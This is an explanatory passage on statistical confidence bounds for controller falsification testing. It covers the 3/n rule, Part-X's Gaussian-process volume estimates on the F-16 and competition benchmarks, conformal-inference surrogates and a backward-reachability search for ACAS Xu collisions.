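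Suppose an engineer draws starting states independently from a fixed probability distribution, and each run has probability *p* of failing. All *n* runs then pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After *n* passes, the engineer can be 95% confident that the failure probability is at most about 3/*n*. For 1,500 runs, the limit in the falsification competition, the bound is 0.2%.

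The 95% is a property of the test, not the controller, and means that if more than 0.2% of starts failed, fewer than 5% of such tests would find no failures.

The rule is a special case of the Clopper-Pearson method, which also gives bounds when some runs fail. Phan, Paoletti and colleagues (2018), in *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems*, used that method to check neural networks that predict whether a state leads to a violation. They estimated each network's error rates on fresh random samples. They also searched for unsafe states that the network had classed as safe, but used those to retrain it. On six systems, the best networks wrongly classed at most 0.33% of test states as safe, and at most 0.15% after such retraining.

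A falsifier's runs don't meet the conditions of the 3/*n* rule, because an optimiser chooses each start based on earlier results. Suppose that after its first 100 runs, a search of 1,500 runs stays in a region that covers 2% of the initial set. The other 1,400 runs give no information about the remaining 98%, where failures might fill several percent of the initial set. Putting *n* = 1,500 into the rule would still give a bound of 0.2% on the failure rate.

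Only the random part of such a search counts towards the bound. ConBO-LS, for example, samples 100 points before it starts to optimise. If those points are independent and uniform and all of them pass, they support a bound of 3%, which the later runs can't lower. An engineer who wants a better bound can reserve part of the budget for uniform sampling. Reserving 750 of 1,500 runs gives a bound of 0.4% if all 750 pass.

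### Many cells and small probabilities

The rule also needs a correction when the pipeline applies it to many cells. Suppose failures fill 0.21% of each of the 64 cells in the finer braking map, and the pipeline makes 1,500 uniform runs in each. It finds a failure in about 61 cells. In the other three, every run passes, so the rule gives a bound of 0.2%, which is too low. Each test had less than a 5% chance of missing the failures, but the unfalsified remainder consists of the cells where the test missed them.

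The simplest correction divides the permitted 5% error by the number of cells. For 64 cells, the bound rises from 3/*n* to about 7.2/*n*, which is 0.48% after 1,500 runs per cell. Getting back to 0.2% takes about 3,600 runs per cell, or 230,000 for the whole map.

A correct bound on the failure rate can still allow failures. In the braking map's cell with speeds below 5 m/s and distances below 10 metres, the car crashes from 8.3% of the starts. Ten uniformly sampled starts include no crashes 42% of the time. After ten passes, the exact upper bound on the crash rate is 26%, which is correct because the actual rate is lower.

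The probability also depends on the distribution of starts. Among starts in that cell less than a metre from the obstacle, 58% lead to a crash. If drivers often start that close, a uniform sample greatly understates the risk. The number of uses matters too, since a controller that fails from 0.2% of its starts fails twice a day on average at a thousand starts a day.

### How Part-X models the space between samples

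Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021) ask what an engineer can conclude when a falsifier uses up its budget without finding a failure. Their algorithm, Part-X, keeps the guided search but adds a statistical model to estimate robustness at points it has not simulated.

The model is a Gaussian process, the same tool that Bayesian optimisation uses. It treats the robustness values at different points as correlated random variables. The correlation between points *x* and *y* is

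exp(−θ₁(x₁ − y₁)² − θ₂(x₂ − y₂)² − …)

A large θ means that robustness can vary quickly in that dimension. The model uses the simulated runs to predict a mean and a standard deviation for every other point. Robustness can jump, so Part-X fits a separate model in each region of the input space and proceeds as follows.

1. In each undecided region, simulate some widely spread inputs and fit a model. Then simulate the inputs that the model considers most likely to lower the robustness.
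2. At many random points in the region, calculate a low and a high estimate of robustness, by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean and adding it.
3. Label the region "satisfying" if even the lowest estimate is above zero, and "violating" if even the highest is below zero.
4. Otherwise, cut the region into equal parts along a randomly chosen dimension and repeat.
5. Continue to simulate some inputs in the labelled regions, and withdraw a label if the updated model no longer supports it.

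At the end, Part-X estimates the *falsification volume*, the volume of inputs for which the models predict a violation. In a "satisfying" region, the model predicts no violation, so the region is still unknown on the pipeline's map.

Pedrielli and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability that the wrongly labelled volume stays within a chosen tolerance. The proof assumes that robustness is smooth within each of several regions and that the model's parameters, including θ, are known. In practice, the algorithm estimates at least some of these parameters from the simulations, so missing a narrow dip in robustness between samples can make the estimates wrong, just as it can for an estimate of L.

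The guarantee is also weak for small samples, because its probability is the product of one factor for each labelled region. With 40 simulations in a region and a 5% significance level, the factor is at most 0.72. Ten such regions reduce the guaranteed probability to less than 4%, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

### The F-16 test

The main experiment uses the F-16 ground-collision avoidance system, where the robustness of a simulation is the aircraft's lowest altitude. The search varied the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw. Pedrielli and colleagues ran Part-X 50 times at each of several starting altitudes, with up to 5,000 simulations each time, and compared it with uniform sampling. The table gives the estimated volume as a percentage of the estimate at 2,300 feet.

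| Starting altitude (ft) | Part-X runs with a failure | Uniform runs with a failure | Part-X volume estimate | Lowest robustness in Part-X runs (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 | 50 | 100% | −38.46 |
| 2,338.0 | 35 | 15 | 0.71% | −0.45 |
| 2,338.2 | 23 | 6 | 0.61% | −0.25 |
| 2,338.4 | 4 | 0 | 0.49% | −0.04 |
| 2,338.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.45% | 0.06 |
| 2,338.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.42% | 0.16 |
| 2,350 | 0 | 0 | 0.0006% | 11.62 |
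| 2,400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 61.68 |

At 2,300 feet, where failures are common, Part-X's volume estimate is within about 1% of the one from uniform sampling. At 2,338.4 feet, uniform sampling found no failures in 250,000 simulations, while four Part-X runs found a failure.

The volume estimate is less useful near the boundary. It hardly changes between 2,338.4 feet, where the system can fail, and 2,338.5 feet, where no run failed. Its 95% confidence interval includes zero at both altitudes. Pedrielli and colleagues call the similar result at 2,350 feet inconclusive and leave the evaluator to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

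The lowest robustness is more informative in this case. It rises by about a foot for every extra foot of starting altitude, so the worst flight that Part-X found would just clear the ground if it started slightly below 2,338.5 feet. This extrapolation doesn't rule out a worse flight that every search missed.

Pedrielli and colleagues calculate the confidence interval from the 50 repeated runs, so it reflects only how much the estimate varies between runs. If all the runs share the same error, the interval can be very narrow and still miss the true value.

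### Part-X's bounds in the 2026 competition

Part-X was the only tool in the 2026 competition to report such bounds. Khandait and colleagues publish them but "refrain from an in-depth analysis". Some of the bounds can be checked against other tools' results on the same benchmarks.

The table below covers selected requirements under Instance 2, which restricts the shape of the input. Part-X had up to 2,000 simulations per run and uniform sampling had 1,500. Run counts are out of ten, with the average number of simulations in brackets.

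| Requirement | Part-X runs with a violation | Part-X bounds on the failing share | Uniform runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 (car's speed limit) | 10 (30.5) | 0 to 0.056% | 0 |
| AT52 (second gear) | 10 (66.5) | 0 to 0 | 10 (74.1) |
| CC1 (last two of five cars stay close) | 10 (17.6) | 28% to 89% | 10 (16.4) |
| CCx (all five cars keep their distance) | 10 (607.1) | 0 to 0 | 6 (396.7) |
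| CC4 (nested requirement on the last two cars) | 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 |
| AFC33 (fuel control in power mode) | 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 |
| SC (steam condenser) | 0 | 0 to 0.0027% | 0 |

CCx is the clearest problem. Part-X found violations in all ten runs, and in nine of ten under Instance 1, yet both bounds are zero under both rules. A single failing input has no volume, so these results don't strictly contradict each other. But uniform sampling also found violations, about once in every 1,400 simulations, which would almost never happen if the failing share were zero. Rounding can't explain the zeros, because the report gives values as small as 0.0027%.

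The same problem occurs with AT52, where failures are more common. About one in 74 uniform samples violated it, and Part-X found a violation in every run, but both bounds for AT52 are zero.

For CC4, Part-X found no violation under either rule and again gave two zeros. Two other tools found violations of it in eight of ten runs each, and the validator confirmed the violations. Two other tools also found violations of AFC33 in all ten runs, one of them with its first simulation each time. An engineer who used only Part-X could have mistaken either pair of zeros for evidence of safety.

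A recurrent neural network controls the steam condenser, whose pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35. No tool found a violation in 2026, but the requirement is false, because FReaK had found a violation in every run the year before. Part-X's upper bound on the failing share of inputs is 0.0027% under Instance 2 and zero under Instance 1. These bounds may be roughly right, since 15,000 uniform samples contained no violation, which limits the failing share to about 0.02%.

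Part-X also gave bounds of zero for the F-16 system, after finding no violations in ten runs. Other tools found violations of that requirement in every run, after averages of 46 to 389 simulations. Failures that common would be hard to miss with 2,000 simulations, so Part-X's setup may have been slightly different. In the 2021 experiment, changing the starting altitude by less than 40 feet reduced failures from every run to none.

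The bounds can also be far too high. For CC1, the lower bound of 28% on the failing share implies that uniform search should need fewer than four simulations on average. It needed 16, which suggests a share of about 6%. The result for AT1 is more plausible. All of its runs found violations, but its upper bound is only 0.056%, which is consistent with uniform sampling finding none.

### What a zero bound can mean

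The number of dimensions probably explains many of the zeros. Under Instance 2, an input for the five cars has 20 throttle values and 20 brake values. Part-X runs about 20 simulations in each undecided region, so a budget of 2,000 is enough for about 100 regions. Halving each of the 40 dimensions once would produce about a trillion regions.

The models in these regions therefore have very little data. Far from any simulated input, a Gaussian process predicts roughly the average robustness of its region. A failing run lowers the prediction only nearby, and in 40 dimensions that neighbourhood can be a tiny part of the region. If the average is well above zero, the model predicts that almost the whole region is safe. Part-X evaluates the model at random points, which may all miss the small area around the failing run.

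The gear requirement AT52 has fewer dimensions, but its robustness has plateaus, and a model fitted to one plateau doesn't show when a drop is nearby.

If all ten runs estimate zero for such reasons, an interval based on the variation between runs also has zero width. This shows only that the fitted models consistently predicted no violation. To check the result, an engineer can run independent uniform samples and compare their failure rate with the interval. This check exposes the error for CCx and CC1, but it would not have exposed the one for CC4, where uniform sampling found no failures.

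### Surrogates with a measured error

A different approach measures the model's error instead of assuming that the model is correct. Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, first train a surrogate to predict robustness from the starting state and other parameters. The surrogate can be a polynomial, a neural network or a Gaussian process. They then compare its predictions with simulations to find an error margin *d* such that

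P(surrogate − d ≤ true robustness ≤ surrogate + d) ≥ 1 − ε

The user chooses ε and the probability distribution from which the parameters are drawn. The margin comes from *conformal inference*, a statistical method that requires no assumptions about the shape of that distribution or the quality of the surrogate.

In the usual version of the method, the engineer sets some simulations aside, calculates the surrogate's error on each, and sorts the errors by size. With 99 such simulations and ε = 5%, the margin *d* is the 95th smallest error. The error on a new simulation from the same distribution is equally likely to fall at any place in the ranking, so it is at most *d* with probability at least 95%.

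To label a region, Fan and colleagues use an optimiser to find the surrogate's lowest and highest predictions in it, then widen that range by *d* at each end. They label the region "safe" if the whole range is above zero, "unsafe" if it is all below zero, and "unknown" if it contains zero. The algorithm splits unknown regions. For example, if the lowest prediction is 0.5 and *d* is 0.3, the widened range starts at 0.2, so the region is labelled "safe".

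A poor surrogate leads to a large *d* and more unknown regions, but it doesn't invalidate the guarantee. This is an advantage over Part-X, whose guarantee depends on its model. Fan and colleagues say their method can potentially provide the desired level of guarantee with any number of samples. With very few samples, however, the usual version gives an infinitely wide range. At ε = 5%, a finite range requires at least 19 simulations not used in training.

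"Safe" again means only that the failure probability is at most ε. The 5% of cases outside the margin could include a crash, even if the surrogate predicts high robustness there. A falsifier's runs can help train the surrogate, but the runs that measure its error must still be independent draws from the stated distribution. If those runs also determine where to split a region, the guarantee needs a further correction.

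Fan and colleagues also define a stronger kind of surrogate, whose error stays below a limit δ for every parameter value. With such a surrogate, systematic sampling could prove a requirement, but they note that these surrogates are generally hard to obtain. Later research has addressed tests in which the distribution changes, and the survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) lists several examples.

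### Collisions found by starting from a proof

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks show that simulations can pass and still miss failures. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove the closed loop safe for all permitted speeds and approach angles. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight, and checked for collisions once a second.

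They simplified the problem by rounding the state before it reaches the network, so the controller has a finite number of possible inputs and the program can run the network on each one. The analysis works backwards from collisions.

1. Divide all the collision states into small sets.
2. For each set and each turn command, calculate exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Run the network on the rounded versions of those earlier states, and keep only the states in which it would have given that command.
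4. Repeat until no states are left, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where an encounter begins.

If no chain leads back to the beginning of an encounter, the system with rounding is safe. If one does, the program simulates the original system, without rounding, from the same start. If that run doesn't end in a collision, the program makes the rounding finer and tries again. Bak and Tran prove that this process eventually either shows that a rounded version is safe or finds a collision in the original system.

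With the coarsest rounding, finding a real collision within the full range of conditions usually took less than a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the network turned it back into the path.

Many of the failures involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so the researchers restricted the speed of the controlled aircraft. They proved in about 32 minutes that the rounded system is safe between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof failed between 950 and 1,000, and they refined the rounding until they found a real collision at 964.1 feet per second. The proof for the higher speeds would apply to an aircraft whose controller rounds its inputs in the same way, but it doesn't cover the original networks.

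An earlier study of 1.5 million simulated encounters, with sensor noise and realistic manoeuvres, had already put the probability of a near mid-air collision at about 1 in 10,000. It did not show whether the networks or the noise and manoeuvres caused the risk. Bak and Tran therefore ran 100 batches of 1.5 million uniform simulations for each type of encounter, under the same ideal assumptions as the proof.

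| | Same altitude throughout | Changing vertical separation |
|---|---|---|
| Average collisions per 1.5 million simulations | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Highest speed of the controlled aircraft in a simulated collision (ft/s) | 452.3 | 343.0 |
| Speed in a collision found by the backward analysis (ft/s) | 881.6 | 964.1 |

When the vertical separation changes, at least 93% of such batches contain no collision. For any of these batches, the 3/*n* rule would bound the failure probability at two in a million. The bound is correct, but the system still has collisions that the backward analysis can find. The collisions that random simulation does find are also unrepresentative, and an engineer who saw only those might conclude that the controller is safe above 500 feet per second.

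The method depends on the problem having few dimensions. The rounded state has only five numbers, and the aircraft's motion under a fixed command is linear. For a quadrotor with many more variables, the number of rounded states would grow just as the number of boxes does under a Lipschitz bound.

### What a failed search is still good for

A defender of falsification can reply that engineers always have more unknown cells than they have time to examine, and that a search that finds no failure helps them choose where to work next. This is true if the search was likely to find a failure if there was one.

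Suppose an engineer initially puts the chance that a cell contains a failure at 20%. If the falsifier finds 90% of failures in similar cells, an unsuccessful search lowers that chance to about 2.4%. If it finds only 10%, the chance is still about 18%. The search would make the cell a low priority in the first case but hardly change its priority in the second.

An engineer can estimate the detection rate from cells with known failures or from controllers with planted faults. Known failures tend to be easy to find, so they make a falsifier look better than it is. The engineer can make planted faults as narrow as desired, but they may not resemble the faults that training produces.

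The competition results also suggest that changing the search method can help more than running more simulations. Uniform sampling found no violation in 15,000 simulations of CC4 under each input rule, while two other tools usually found one within 1,500.

Part-X can help with these choices even when its volume bounds are unreliable. Its partition shows where the models predict low robustness or have too little data, and Pedrielli and colleagues propose directing further simulations there. Part-X can also analyse another falsifier's runs without adding new ones, and the next search can then target the regions with too few runs to fit a model.
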